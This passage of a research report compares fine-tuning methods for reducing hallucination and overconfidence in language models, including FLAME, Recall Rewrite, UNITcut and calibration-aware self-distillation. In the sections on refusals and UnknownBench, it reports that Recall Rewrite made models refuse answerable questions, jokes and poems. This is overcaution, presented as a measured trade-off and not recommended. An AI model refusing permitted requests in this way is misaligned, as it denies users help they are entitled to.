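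### What to expect from a faithful paraphrase

If the behaviour-cloning argument is right, a paraphrase that keeps every unknown fact should encourage as much guessing as the original. Either version of the answer about Ada Verrin trains the model to give a birth year and a teacher's name that it doesn't know. When asked about another composer it knows nothing about, a model trained on the paraphrase should be just as likely to make up these details, although its answer may sound more like its usual style.

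Rewriting should also do little to prevent overwriting, because the damage depends on the subject and the new fact, and a paraphrase changes neither. The model should still make about as many new mistakes about composers it used to know, especially those whose names or descriptions resemble Verrin's. Rewriting could reduce the changes that come from learning a person's wording, but the evidence suggests that these do little harm to the model's knowledge of facts. Kaplan and colleagues found that learning the question format shifted the model's internal representations by about 5%, even when it caused almost no forgetting. With name-like labels, the shift grew to about 11%.

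Any comparison between paraphrases and originals also has to run long enough for the model to learn the unknown facts. In Gekhman and colleagues' experiment, those facts did almost no harm before the model learned them, so a short training run could make both versions look safe.

The two accounts differ more clearly on what would happen if a developer trained on the paraphrase with a snapshot penalty. If overwriting is the problem, the model should retain most of its knowledge of other composers. But the frozen copy has already learned to answer every question in the training format, so a penalty that keeps the model close to that copy wouldn't teach it to say "I don't know" about composers it has no information about.

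## Whether the model's own text lowers hallucination, and which facts it must leave out

A developer who starts with the human answer about Ada Verrin could train a model on any of four texts.

| Target | What the model might train on |
|---|---|
| Human answer | "Belgian cellist-composer, b. 1871, pupil of Emil Roskam." |
| Faithful self-rewrite | "Ada Verrin was a Belgian composer and cellist. She was born in 1871 and studied with Emil Roskam." |
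| Self-generated answer | "Ada Verrin was a Belgian composer and cellist, born in Ghent in 1880." |
| Answer stripped of unknown claims | "Belgian cellist-composer." |

The faithful rewrite still contains the two facts that the model can't recall. The self-generated answer leaves those facts out but includes a made-up birthplace and year. Only the stripped answer is limited to what the model can recall. Researchers have compared the three targets other than the faithful rewrite by counting false claims, and stripping has worked best. No published study appears to have tested faithful self-rewrites of human answers in this way, though one experiment comes close.

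### Own words, borrowed facts

That experiment is a pilot study by Lin, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *FLAME*. They had Llama 2 7B, before any fine-tuning, write two sets of biographies of 500 people, one from memory after seeing a few examples and the other with documents from a search tool as well. They then trained one copy of the model on each set and asked both copies to write about 183 other people from memory.

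The same model wrote both training sets, so both were in its own words. The retrieved documents were privileged context, like the human answer in self-rewriting. The last two rows of the table show the results after Lin and colleagues continued training with direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on pairs of answers to make the preferred one more probable relative to the other.

| Model | FActScore | Correct facts per biography | Wrong facts per biography |
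|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, writing from memory | 39.1 | 14.4 | 22.0 |
| Untrained, with retrieved documents | 55.4 | 18.6 | 15.9 |
| SFT on biographies written from memory | 37.9 | 13.4 | 21.8 |
| SFT on biographies written with documents | 35.7 | 13.5 | 23.7 |
| DPO, both answers from memory, more accurate one preferred | 41.6 | 15.4 | 20.7 |
| DPO, answer written with documents preferred | 23.5 | 12.7 | 34.9 |

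The model wrote much more accurate biographies when given documents, but training on those biographies made it less accurate than training on ones it wrote without documents. Both SFT models stated about the same number of correct facts, but the one trained on the document-aided biographies stated about two more wrong ones. Lin and colleagues attribute this to facts in the documents that the model didn't know, which taught it to supply that kind of detail without having the documents.

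The SFT difference is only 2.2 points, from one small model. The DPO result is more striking: after training to prefer the better-informed answers, the model stated almost three wrong facts for every correct one. The pilot suggests that familiar wording doesn't prevent the harm from training on unfamiliar facts. It had no human-written biographies for comparison, so it can't show whether a faithful rewrite is better or worse than the original.

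### How FLAME replaces human answers

Lin and colleagues concluded that a model should learn to give factual answers by training on text it can produce unaided. Biographies always require facts, but many other prompts don't, so their method, FLAME, first uses a fine-tuned copy of the model to classify whether each prompt needs a factual answer. A request for a brief history of coffee needs one, unlike a request for a story about a pig who goes to the moon.

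The human answers to non-factual prompts stay in the training set. For each factual prompt, the pretrained model is given up to five similar prompts with their human answers, then generates ten answers that replace the human one. It is never given the human answer to the prompt itself, so its answers are not rewrites.

Lin and colleagues tested this on Llama 2 70B with 3,200 prompts from Open Assistant, a crowd-written collection of conversations. The win rate in the table comes from AlpacaEval and is measured against the model trained on human answers.

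| Training answers | Win rate | Biography FActScore | Correct facts | Wrong facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 50.0 | 44.7 | 21.1 | 26.8 |
| Self-generated for every prompt | 48.1 | 48.5 | 19.6 | 20.6 |
| Self-generated for factual prompts only (FLAME) | 51.2 | 49.5 | 19.9 | 19.5 |

FLAME removed about seven wrong facts and about one correct one per biography. FActScore rose from 38.6 to 41.4 on the factual prompts in AlpacaEval, but barely changed on FAVA, a set of knowledge-heavy prompts, going from 54.4 to 54.2. FLAME reduced the harm that fine-tuning did to accuracy, but its model was still less accurate on biographies than the pretrained model, which scored 53.1 with a few examples in its prompt.

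The full method adds a DPO stage, and the advantage of the self-generated answers remained after it. After DPO on ordinary helpfulness preferences, the biography score was 42.3 for the model first fine-tuned on human answers and 46.3 for the one first fine-tuned on FLAME's answers. Adding preferences for factual accuracy raised the FLAME model's score to 47.9.

### The same writer with different claims

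A self-generated answer differs from a human one in both wording and claims, so FLAME's gain could have come from either. *The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* (2025) describes an experiment that largely separates the two. For biographies, the human-written (gold) source was the opening section of each person's Wikipedia article, and the other source was ten answers that the model wrote from memory. The researchers split both into atomic claims, selected some, and had a separate model, Llama 3 8B Instruct, merge them into a new text. Because the same model wrote the final text from both sources, the training sets differed mainly in their claims.

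The researchers selected claims with two filters. The external filter keeps a claim if a checking model finds support for it in the Wikipedia article. The internal filter uses a probe, a small classifier that predicts whether a claim is true from the model's internal activations as it processes the claim. The checking model labelled claims about a separate group of people, and the researchers trained the probe on those labelled claims. As a control, they also selected claims at random from the model's own claims.

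Shorter answers tend to be more accurate, so length could have confounded the results. The researchers therefore kept the number of claims in each training example the same across conditions. These are the results for biographies by Mistral-7B-Instruct.

| Source of the claims | Selection | Supported claims (%) | Claims per answer | Refusals (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | – | 29.6 | 63.1 | 1.2 |
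| Wikipedia | First claims in the article | 54.9 | 10.1 | 26.9 |
| Wikipedia | Internal filter | 66.9 | 10.6 | 32.2 |
| The model | Random | 53.4 | 12.5 | 28.5 |
| The model | External filter | 69.5 | 11.2 | 27.6 |
| The model | Internal filter | 76.6 | 10.5 | 29.3 |

The control raised accuracy from 29.6% to 53.4%, probably because the model learned to make roughly 12 claims instead of 63 and to refuse more than a quarter of the time. Much of the improvement therefore did not come from choosing accurate claims.

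Among the trained models, replacing Wikipedia's claims with a random sample of the model's own made almost no difference (54.9% against 53.4%). Choosing which claims to keep mattered far more. Applying the internal filter to the Wikipedia text made the model 12 points more accurate, even though the researchers assumed that all the claims it removed were true.

*The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* reports that filtered generated data beat gold data by 4 to 33 points. Without filtering, training on the model's own claims led to higher scores than gold data in six of the nine combinations of model and subject, and lower scores in three. On definitions of medical terms, for example, Mistral scored 56.8% after training on the Wikipedia claims and 41.1% after training on a random selection of its own. Llama 2 7B Chat scored 48.9% and 41.2% in the same comparison.

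The advantage of the internal filter over the external one is harder to interpret. Claims that only the internal filter accepted tended to be less detailed, and "was a composer" is harder to get wrong than "was born in 1871". The researchers controlled for the number of claims but not for how specific they were. They also trained on the gold data for ten times as many steps, to allow for the ten generated samples per person. The extra training could have put the gold data at a disadvantage, since Gekhman and colleagues found that unknown facts do most of their harm once a model has memorized them.

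A further test suggests the models learned how much to say, not just which facts to repeat. After Mistral was trained on internally filtered descriptions of books and films, its accuracy on biographies rose to 68.6%, although the training data included none. It wrote about 14 claims per answer and refused 44.5% of the time.

### Testing whether a model can recall a claim

Becker and colleagues compared several ways of keeping unknown claims out of training data. They started from Qwen3-4B-Base, a pretrained model without instruction tuning, and used 3,468 prompts from Open Assistant. One copy trained on the human answers. The others trained on versions produced by four methods:

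- FLAME replaces human answers to factual prompts with the model's own.
- UNITcut, which Wu, Ni and colleagues proposed in 2025, splits the human answer into claims and deletes those to which the model assigns a low probability in context.
- Evidence Rewrite has the model write an answer and then a longer version of it. It checks the claims against Wikipedia, and another model writes a new answer from those that pass.
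- Recall Rewrite starts from the human answer, tests whether the model can recall each claim, and has another model edit out the claims that fail.

UNITcut takes little compute, but improbable wording can cause it to delete a fact the model knows. Recall Rewrite avoids this problem by using questions.

For one of the prompts, "what is dark matter", the human answer describes dark matter as a hypothetical form of matter that doesn't interact with the electromagnetic field and makes up about 85% of the matter in the known universe. OpenAI's gpt-5-mini lists the claims in the answer, along with any unstated knowledge needed to write it. For each claim that depends on knowledge, it writes five questions that should make sense without the original answer. The base model answers each question twice, and gpt-5-mini marks each of the ten answers as stating the claim, contradicting it or doing neither.

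The claim counts as known if it meets both conditions:

questions with at least one answer that states the claim ≥ 2

questions with at least one answer that contradicts the claim ≤ 2

For the 85% claim, all ten answers gave 27%, which is dark matter's share of the universe's total mass and energy. None of the five questions produced an answer that stated the claim, and all five produced contradictions, so the claim failed both conditions. The editor deleted that sentence and left the other one unchanged. The deleted claim was true, but the model would have had to learn it from the demonstration. The same process should reduce the Verrin answer to her nationality and occupation.

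The test sometimes rejects claims it should keep. One human answer stated that Warsaw became the capital of the Polish–Lithuanian Commonwealth in 1596. The date was the only new information in the claim, and the model gave it correctly in nine of ten answers. But every question also asked for the city, and the model named the wrong one for three of them. The limit was two contradictions, so the editor removed the claim. Of the 8,199 claims removed across the dataset, 392 were supported by at least six answers.

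If too little remains after editing, gpt-5-mini replaces the answer with a refusal, which happened for 302 prompts. Otherwise the changes were small. About four fifths of the knowledge-dependent claims passed, and the median edited answer kept 97% of its original length.

### What the four methods achieved

Becker and colleagues asked each model for biographies of 500 people. They also used WildHalu, a set of questions about 500 subjects, including people, places and products. About half of these subjects have no Wikipedia page. Their FActScore counts a refusal as fully supported, so the table also gives the share of supported claims in the answers that weren't refusals.

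| Training answers | Biographies refused | Supported claims in biographies | Share supported, biographies (%) | FActScore, biographies | Share supported, WildHalu (%) | FActScore, WildHalu |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 4 | 5,061 | 36.0 | 34.1 | 76.6 | 74.4 |
| FLAME | 6 | 5,066 | 34.0 | 33.4 | 73.0 | 74.4 |
| UNITcut | 3 | 5,043 | 45.1 | 43.1 | 81.2 | 79.4 |
| Evidence Rewrite | 6 | 3,663 | 42.3 | 39.9 | 80.1 | 78.3 |
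| Recall Rewrite | 252 | 2,561 | 56.2 | 76.4 | 84.2 | 84.1 |

FLAME did no better than the human answers. Recall Rewrite had the highest accuracy, but its model refused to write half the biographies and stated about half as many supported facts. Based on the percentages, its unsupported claims probably fell much further, from about 9,000 to about 2,000.

UNITcut may be the better choice for someone who wants as much correct information as possible. The model trained with it produced almost exactly as many supported facts as the one trained on human answers, but only about 6,100 unsupported claims, compared with about 9,000.

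In these results, a model's own wording was neither necessary nor sufficient for reducing hallucination. The most accurate model in Recall Rewrite trained on text that was still mostly in human wording, because gpt-5-mini had edited the human answers under instructions to change as little as possible. FLAME's factual answers were entirely in the trained model's own words, and training on them didn't help.

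Recall Rewrite also worked on a second model, OLMo 3 7B, but the effect was smaller. The share of supported claims in biographies rose from 37.3% to 47.3%, and refusals rose from 3 to 120.

### How much of the gain comes from refusing

The rise in biography FActScore from 34.1 to 76.4 overstates how much more accurate the model's biographies became, because each of its 252 refusals counts as 100%. The 248 biographies it did write average about 52%, compared with about 34% for the model trained on human answers.

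Even that comparison is uneven, because the people the model refused to describe were mostly those it had learned least about. Becker and colleagues also published counts for the 248 people whom both models described. The model trained on human answers averaged 14.7 true and 15.6 false claims about them (49% true), while the Recall Rewrite model averaged 10.3 true and 8.0 false (56% true). About 12 points of the 20-point gain in the share of supported claims therefore came from declining to describe the harder cases, and about 8 came from describing the others more accurately.

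Refusing was usually the right choice. The model trained on human answers attempted 248 of the 252 biographies that the Recall Rewrite model refused, and in 224 of them fewer than 40% of its claims were true. It described Maja Jager, a Danish archer, as a Swedish singer who had competed in Eurovision. Only one of the 248 biographies, that of the Brazilian president Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, was mostly correct.

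The refusals on WildHalu were less accurate. The Recall Rewrite model refused 55 questions, including eight that the other model had answered mostly correctly. One of the eight was about the blood thinner Lovenox, and all 21 claims in the other model's answer were supported.

The Recall Rewrite model can still do badly when it guesses. When asked about Glaceon, a Pokémon, it invented a wing colour and a tail shape. It made 15 false claims, compared with four from the model trained on human answers.

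The refusals in the training data account for much of these results. When Becker and colleagues trained a model on the same edited answers but only 100 of the 302 refusals, it refused 66 biographies instead of 252. The share of supported claims fell from 56.2% to 43.9%, slightly below UNITcut's, and FActScore fell from 76.4 to 49.7.

### Putting the unknown claims back

Refusals in the training data don't work on their own, however. Becker and colleagues built three versions of the Recall Rewrite dataset, each with the same 1,777 answered prompts and 302 refusals. All the knowledge-dependent claims in the answers were known in the first version, half were known in the second, and none were known in the third. Claims that didn't depend on knowledge stayed in all three.

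| Known claims in the answers | Biographies refused | Supported claims in biographies | Share supported, biographies (%) | FActScore, biographies | Share supported, WildHalu (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 214 | 2,679 | 51.8 | 69.9 | 84.7 |
| 50% | 13 | 4,268 | 39.5 | 38.7 | 78.7 |
| 0% | 4 | 3,680 | 39.1 | 38.4 | 79.0 |

About one training example in seven was a refusal in every version, but only models whose other training answers stayed within their knowledge learned to refuse requests for biographies often. This is the clearest support so far for the behaviour-cloning argument. Unlike the models that Kaplan and colleagues trained, these models could decline to answer, and training on unknown claims almost stopped them from doing so. Damage to stored facts wouldn't obviously cause that.

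*TruthRL* (2025) reports a similar contrast. Ordinary SFT on correct answers raised both accuracy and hallucination, especially without retrieved documents. RFT and R-Tuning, two fine-tuning methods that take account of the model's existing knowledge, produced much less hallucination with little or no loss of accuracy.

In Becker and colleagues' experiment, an even mix of known and unknown claims gave no better accuracy than unknown claims alone. Removing only some of the unknown claims might therefore help little. But Becker and colleagues tested no mixes between 50% and 100% known claims, where the change occurs, so their results can't show how many unknown claims a dataset can contain before the model stops refusing.

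The original human answers don't fill that gap, even though about 79% of their knowledge-dependent claims were known and the model trained on them refused only four biographies. That dataset was larger and contained none of the added refusals, so the comparison isn't fair. The three versions also differed in length, averaging 16.5, 13.8 and 12.6 claims per answer. Shorter training answers should normally improve accuracy, so length probably doesn't explain why the first version did best.

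Leaving out facts the model doesn't know makes sense when the aim is to teach it how to answer. If the developer wants it to learn those facts, snapshot regularization is a better fit.

### Questions the model should have answered

A model can look better at recognizing its limits just by refusing more often. Becker and colleagues checked for this with UnknownBench, which has equal numbers of answerable and unanswerable questions. The unanswerable ones rest on a false premise (FalseQA), ask about an invented concept (NEC), or replace a noun in a real question with something that doesn't exist (RefuNQ). The published precision and recall are enough to calculate how often each model refused an answerable question.

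| Test | Training answers | Unanswerable questions refused (%) | Answerable questions refused (%) | Correct decisions overall (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FalseQA | Human | 56.6 | 11.5 | 72.6 |
| FalseQA | Recall Rewrite | 64.1 | 22.5 | 70.8 |
| NEC | Human | 43.9 | 11.7 | 66.1 |
| NEC | Recall Rewrite | 66.3 | 26.6 | 69.9 |
| RefuNQ | Human | 50.7 | 24.2 | 63.3 |
| RefuNQ | Recall Rewrite | 79.1 | 47.3 | 65.9 |

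Recall Rewrite made the model refuse more questions, both answerable and unanswerable. On RefuNQ, its refusal rate rose by 28 points on unanswerable questions and 23 points on answerable ones. The share of correct decisions rose by less than four points on two of the three tests and fell on the other.

Becker and colleagues emphasize the F1 score, which combines precision and recall. Recall Rewrite had the highest F1 score in all three tests. On NEC, it scored 68.8, compared with 56.4 with human answers. But F1 doesn't count decisions to answer questions that should be answered, so it makes the trade-off look more favourable than the overall share of correct decisions does.

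Some of the unnecessary refusals came from mistakes in the training data. In one prompt, the user wrote that all pizzas are food and that they had eaten no food that day, then asked whether they had eaten any pizzas. The human answer was a correct "No", and every claim in it passed the test, but gpt-5-mini still replaced it with a refusal. It did the same with the answers to requests for a joke and for a drawing of a cat made from text characters. The trained model later refused 30 of 541 prompts on a test of instruction following, most of them requests for jokes, poems and other creative writing. Those refusals account for the whole drop in its score on that test, from 57.5% to 54.3%.

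A stricter rule, such as never allowing a refusal when the editor has removed nothing, could prevent some of this. But a model that is unsure about a fact would still have to risk either an error or an unnecessary refusal.

### Why FLAME helped in one study and not in the other

Lin and colleagues found that FLAME raised biography FActScore by 4.8 points over human answers, while Becker and colleagues found that it lowered the score by 0.7 points. Both studies used Open Assistant prompts, but they differed in several other ways that could affect the score.

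The first study used a 70-billion-parameter model, and the second used a 4-billion-parameter one. Self-generated answers are only as accurate as the model that writes them, and smaller models usually recall fewer facts. With a few examples in the prompt, the pretrained Llama 2 70B scored 53.1 on biographies, while the 7B version scored 39.1 in the pilot. FLAME's training text for the smaller Qwen model probably contained more fabrications, which the model then trained on as correct answers.

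Evidence Rewrite provides some support for this explanation. It also starts with the model's own answers but removes claims that Wikipedia doesn't support. In biographies, 42.3% of its model's claims were supported, compared with 34.0% for FLAME. Part of that difference comes from having the model expand its answers before the check. Without the expansion, the figure was 37.8%.

Recall Rewrite also avoids the problem, because it only removes claims from human answers. One of the model's false beliefs can enter the training text only if the human writer made the same mistake.

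The number of samples may also matter. Lin and colleagues trained on ten self-generated answers to each factual prompt, while the procedure Becker and colleagues describe uses one, but neither study tested the effect of this difference. If the model writes ten answers about Verrin, it will probably call her Belgian in nearly all of them but give several different birth years. The gradients for those years partly cancel out. With one answer, an invented year becomes the only target, and the model learns to state it with more confidence.

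Finally, the studies scored different numbers of people with different fact-checking systems, and the original gain was modest, with no gain on FAVA. A gain of that size could easily disappear in a new setting, even without a single decisive cause. The mixed results for randomly selected claims in *The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* also suggest that how much self-generated text helps depends on the model and the subject.

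### The comparison that is missing

None of these experiments includes a faithful self-rewrite of a human answer. Yang and colleagues included knowledge benchmarks in their 2024 work on self-rewriting, but they didn't count the false claims in long answers.

The closest recent test of rewriting does not measure hallucination either. In *Continually Post-training Small Models via Synthetic Self-distillation*, Koh, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5 models with 0.5, 1.5 and 3 billion parameters on science, tool use and medicine. Models this small are poor at rewriting demonstrations. In tool use, the average accuracy of their rewrites fell to 60%, and some rewrites left out the reasoning. The researchers therefore had a larger Qwen2.5 model, with 7 or 14 billion parameters, restate each answer, and kept a rewrite only if its final answer matched the original.

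Models trained on the rewrites averaged 56.4% accuracy on the new tasks, compared with 52.2% for models trained on the original answers. In medicine, training on the originals lowered accuracy from 42.3% to 35.4%, while training on rewrites from one of the larger models raised it to 45.9%. Training on the rewrites also preserved slightly more of the models' other abilities. These are measures of task accuracy and forgetting, so they don't show whether the models became less likely to make up facts.

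The evidence suggests that a faithful self-rewrite would reduce hallucination little, if at all, because it keeps any claims the model doesn't know. In Lin and colleagues' pilot, text in the model's own words did harm when it contained outside facts. In *The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning*, accuracy changed with the choice of claims even though one model wrote all the final texts. In Becker and colleagues' experiment, unknown claims determined whether the model refused often or hardly ever.

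A real rewrite might do better or worse than that, because models sometimes drop or invent facts when rewriting. A larger rewriter, like the one Koh and colleagues used, can also add true facts that the smaller model has never learned, and a check on the final answer wouldn't catch them.

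## Calibration when the rewriter has seen the answer

Seeing a reference answer can make a model more confident than it would be on its own. Suppose a model solves a maths problem in 3 of 10 attempts, so its confidence should be about 30% if it is well calibrated. A developer then shows it the solution and asks it to rewrite the solution in its own words and state its confidence. The model goes straight to the result and says it is 95% confident. That is reasonable while it can see the solution, but the training example contains only the problem and the rewritten text. The model therefore learns to claim 95% confidence in an answer it reaches only 30% of the time without help.

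Training should also make the model better at such problems, so its overconfidence may not grow even if its stated confidence does. If its success rate rises from 30% to 60% while its stated confidence rises from 80% to 95%, its overconfidence shrinks from 50 points to 35. The risk of overconfidence is greatest on problems unlike the training examples, where the model may still sound more confident without being more skilled.

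Human answers have the same fault. A person who knows Ada Verrin's birth year writes "1871" without hedging, and a model trained on that sentence learns to state a year with the same confidence. The question for this report is whether rewriting makes the problem better or worse.

### Three signs of confidence

A model can state its confidence as a number or in a phrase such as "I'm fairly sure". Its token probabilities are another sign of confidence. A model that gives 1871 a probability of 0.01 is unsure of the year, however it phrases the sentence. A model can also hedge or correct itself while it works, with words such as "wait" and "maybe". These words often introduce a check, so removing them can change the answer as well as its tone.

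Fine-tuning can make one confidence score more informative and another less so, which means a result for one score doesn't necessarily hold for others. *Confident in a Confidence Score* (2026) tested how well various scores rank a model's outputs by quality, where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. On a reading-comprehension task, ordinary SFT raised the ranking performance of average token probability from 0.06 to 0.35, but lowered that of a score based on the model's most probable alternative outputs from 0.09 to −0.24. On grade-school maths, neither score was useful before or after SFT.

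### What the theory proves

The fullest version of the argument comes from Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Certainty*. They study on-policy self-distillation, in which a teacher that can see the reference scores the student's own answers. Let X be the prompt, Z the reference, and R equal 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if not. The chances of success without and with the reference are

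μ(X) = P(R = 1 | X)

μ_T(X, Z) = P(R = 1 | X, Z)

Their first proposition is that if the reference carries information about correctness that the prompt lacks, no rule that uses the prompt alone can reproduce μ_T. The best prediction, judged by squared error, is μ(X), and the error that remains is

E[ Var( μ_T(X, Z) | X ) ] > 0

For example, suppose a problem comes with one of two hints. One appears 30% of the time and guarantees success, and the other appears 70% of the time and guarantees failure. The best prediction without seeing the hint is a 0.3 probability of success, which has an average squared error of 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. A student that learned to state 0.3 would be perfectly calibrated, so this proposition doesn't by itself imply overconfidence.

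The second proposition concerns H, the entropy (or spread) of the possible answers A:

E[ H(A | X, Z) ] = H(A | X) − I(A; Z | X) < H(A | X)

Here I(A; Z | X) is how much the reference reveals about the answer. A teacher that sees the reference has fewer plausible continuations, and training pushes the student towards the same narrow range.

Overconfidence enters with the third proposition. If references never lower the average chance of success on any prompt, and raise it on some, then

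E[ μ_T(X, Z) − μ(X) ] > 0

For the problem that the model solves three times in ten, seeing a correct solution raises its chance of success to nearly 1, so the teacher's confidence is about 0.7 too high for the student, which answers without the solution. The proof mostly averages its assumption over the prompts, but the assumption is realistic because developers choose references for their correctness.

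The first two proofs also need more than one possible reference for the same prompt. If the prompt determines the reference, I(A; Z | X) is zero by definition, even though showing the model the reference still changes what it writes. More importantly, none of the propositions accounts for the increase in μ(X) during training, so whether overconfidence grows or shrinks has to be measured.

### Stated confidence rose, but accuracy rose more

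Zhang and colleagues asked models to end each answer with a confidence between 0 and 1. The table shows the results before and after on-policy self-distillation using Shenfeld and colleagues' (2026) method. The gap is average confidence minus accuracy, in percentage points.

| Model and task | Accuracy (%) | Stated confidence (%) | Gap | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, science | 31.0 → 49.1 | 89.7 → 97.2 | 58.7 → 48.1 | 0.587 → 0.486 |
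| Qwen3-8B, tool use | 64.7 → 67.6 | 97.1 → 99.6 | 32.4 → 32.0 | 0.324 → 0.321 |
| Olmo-3-7B-Instruct, science | 33.8 → 45.2 | 83.1 → 88.2 | 49.3 → 43.0 | 0.492 → 0.429 |
| Olmo-3-7B-Instruct, tool use | 54.4 → 67.6 | 91.1 → 98.1 | 36.7 → 30.5 | 0.367 → 0.304 |

*The Illusion of Certainty* reports figures in which self-distillation reduced overconfidence, although the paper describes it as making overconfidence worse. Stated confidence rose in all four cases, but accuracy rose by more, so the gap between them narrowed and calibration error fell each time. The same happened in four further comparisons with SDPO, a related method in which the teacher sees one of the model's successful attempts. The models were still severely overconfident after self-distillation.

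After training, the models' confidence sometimes became worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. The paper measures this by the chance that a correct answer gets higher confidence than an incorrect one, counting ties as failures. For Qwen on tool use, this chance fell from 0.40 to 0.09, because the trained model reported near-certainty almost every time. It also fell for Olmo on science, but rose in the other two cases. The tool-use results look less reliable than the science ones because the tool-use accuracies are all multiples of 1/68, which suggests the test had only 68 requests.

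Two details weaken the case that seeing the reference caused the overconfidence. First, GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that uses no reference-aware teacher, had a higher calibration error than SDPO in three of four comparisons. Second, in the published tool-use example, the demonstration given to the teacher ends with the line "Confidence: 1.0". The teacher could copy that figure without becoming more confident, and ordinary human demonstrations contain no such line.

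The results on unfamiliar tasks fit the argument better. After Olmo trained on tool use, its accuracy on science fell from 33.8% to 32.9%, while its stated confidence rose from 83.1% to 90.3% and its calibration error rose from 0.492 to 0.574. This matches the prediction that confidence transfers to new tasks more than skill does. The other three transfers between tasks also raised the error, but only by 0.005 to 0.014. One of them is the case the paper calls a complete collapse, in which Qwen's error on science rose from 0.587 before any training to 0.599.

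### Replacing the stated confidence

Zhang and colleagues propose to let the reference teach the answer but not the confidence. Their method, Calibration-Aware On-Policy Distillation (CaOPD), has the student attempt each prompt K times without the reference, and a checker marks the attempts. The estimated success rate is

μ̂(x) = (number of correct attempts) / K

This number replaces the confidence at the end of the student's answer and in the teacher's reference, and training then proceeds as before. A problem that the student solves in 3 of 10 attempts would carry the line "Confidence: 0.3", next to reasoning that still benefits from the solution. The method measures the rate again during training, so the target rises as the student improves.

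| Model and task | Gap, without → with CaOPD | ECE | Right answer ranked above wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, science | 48.1 → −11.8 | 0.486 → 0.266 | 0.387 → 0.599 |
| Qwen3-8B, tool use | 32.0 → −0.7 | 0.321 → 0.228 | 0.085 → 0.555 |
| Olmo-3-7B-Instruct, science | 43.0 → 8.1 | 0.429 → 0.176 | 0.397 → 0.568 |
| Olmo-3-7B-Instruct, tool use | 30.5 → 17.0 | 0.304 → 0.177 | 0.503 → 0.580 |

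Accuracy stayed about the same or rose. On unfamiliar tasks, the calibration error was lower than the untrained model's in all four cases. But the average gap makes the method look better than it is. For Qwen on tool use, the gap of −0.7 looks nearly perfect, but the ECE was 0.228 because the model's confidence was much too high in some bins and much too low in others. On science, the same model became underconfident by 12 points.

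With only one attempt (K = 1), every target is 0 or 1, and the models stayed overconfident. Eight attempts allow nine possible values, and more than eight brought little further improvement. Where no checker exists, the method can count how often the student's attempts agree with an answer written with access to the reference. This raised Qwen's ECE on science only slightly, from 0.266 to 0.271.

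Fine-tuning on measured confidence is older than self-distillation. *Teaching Models to Express Their Uncertainty in Words* (2022) fine-tuned GPT-3 on its own answers to arithmetic questions, attaching low confidence to the kinds of question the model usually got wrong.

Offline self-rewriting could use the same repair with little extra work. The procedure in *Mind the Gap* already collects ten unaided attempts at each problem, so a developer could add the success rate to the rewrite. That rate would describe the model before training, though, so it would be too low once the model had learned from the data. Long factual answers would need a rate for each claim. A single rate for the Verrin answer would not distinguish her nationality, which the model can give correctly without help, from her teacher's name, which it can't.

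Most rewriting procedures also discard incorrect text, so any confidence stated in the training data accompanies a correct answer, and the model gets no examples of when confidence should be low. To address this, *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) trained reasoning and answers only on correct responses, but trained stated confidence on both correct and incorrect ones. This gave better calibration than training everything on correct responses, with almost no loss of accuracy.

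### Less hedging, fewer corrections

Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?*, studied how a reference affects the reasoning itself. They gave DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a model that reasons at length before answering, 100 maths problems that it solved only some of the time. They counted how often it used ten words that tend to signal doubt, including "wait", "maybe" and "check".

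| What the model saw besides the problem | Correct (%) | Average tokens | Doubt words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 30 | 13,054 | 182.5 |
| A solution without its reasoning | 78 | 12,036 | 159.8 |
| An answer it had written with the full solution in view | 95 | 2,808 | 24.1 |
| The full solution, reasoning included | 98 | 1,873 | 8.8 |

Showing the model the full solution cut the number of doubt words by 95%, mostly because its answers got shorter. Doubt words per thousand tokens fell from 14 to 5. The model's next-token predictions also became more concentrated, with average entropy falling from 0.385 to 0.218.

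The second row matters most for human demonstrations, which usually give a finished solution without the false starts. Given only the finished solution, the model still did most of the reasoning itself and hedged nearly as much as before. A terse human solution to a hard problem may therefore suppress far less doubt than a full reasoning trace would. This doesn't hold for factual answers, because "b. 1871" is enough to make the model certain of the year.

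Kim and colleagues next ran an experiment very close to offline self-rewriting. They fine-tuned the model on either 800 correct answers it had written unaided or 800 it had written with the full solution in view. The scores are percentages on four maths tests.

| Training text | AIME24 | AIME25 | AMC23 | MATH500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.8 | 37.9 | 89.1 | 92.2 |
| Written unaided | 51.0 | 40.0 | 87.7 | 90.9 |
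| Written with the solution in view | 20.2 | 12.7 | 57.0 | 65.5 |

Every training answer was correct and in the model's own words, yet training on the second set lowered the model's score on AIME24, a math competition for strong high school students, by more than 60%. Kim and colleagues attribute the drop to the loss of expressed doubt. A model that has learned to write as if it already had the solution doesn't stop to check for mistakes when it solves problems on its own.

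Length could also explain the drop in scores. The unaided answers averaged about 12,000 tokens and the others about 2,000, so the model may have scored lower because it learned to reason for less time, whatever words it used. To test the role of doubt more directly, Kim and colleagues trained the model with GRPO while penalizing the ten words. Its answers became shorter and its scores fell, though less than with self-distillation. This supports their account but doesn't separate the effect of doubt from that of length, and penalizing "check" probably also discourages the model from checking its work.

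The damage seems larger than earlier results on self-rewriting would suggest, since those mostly found gains in maths. The models in those studies generally wrote short solutions with little self-correction for rewriting to remove, but this model depended on self-correction.

### Where the loss of doubt does harm

The same paper found similar effects with on-policy self-distillation. SDPO lowered the model's AIME24 score by about 40% when the teacher saw the full solution, while GRPO raised it slightly. A version of GPT-5.4 counted 21.4 expressions of uncertainty per answer before training, 9.2 after SDPO and 24.4 after GRPO. Leaving the reasoning out of the teacher's solution reduced the damage but didn't remove it.

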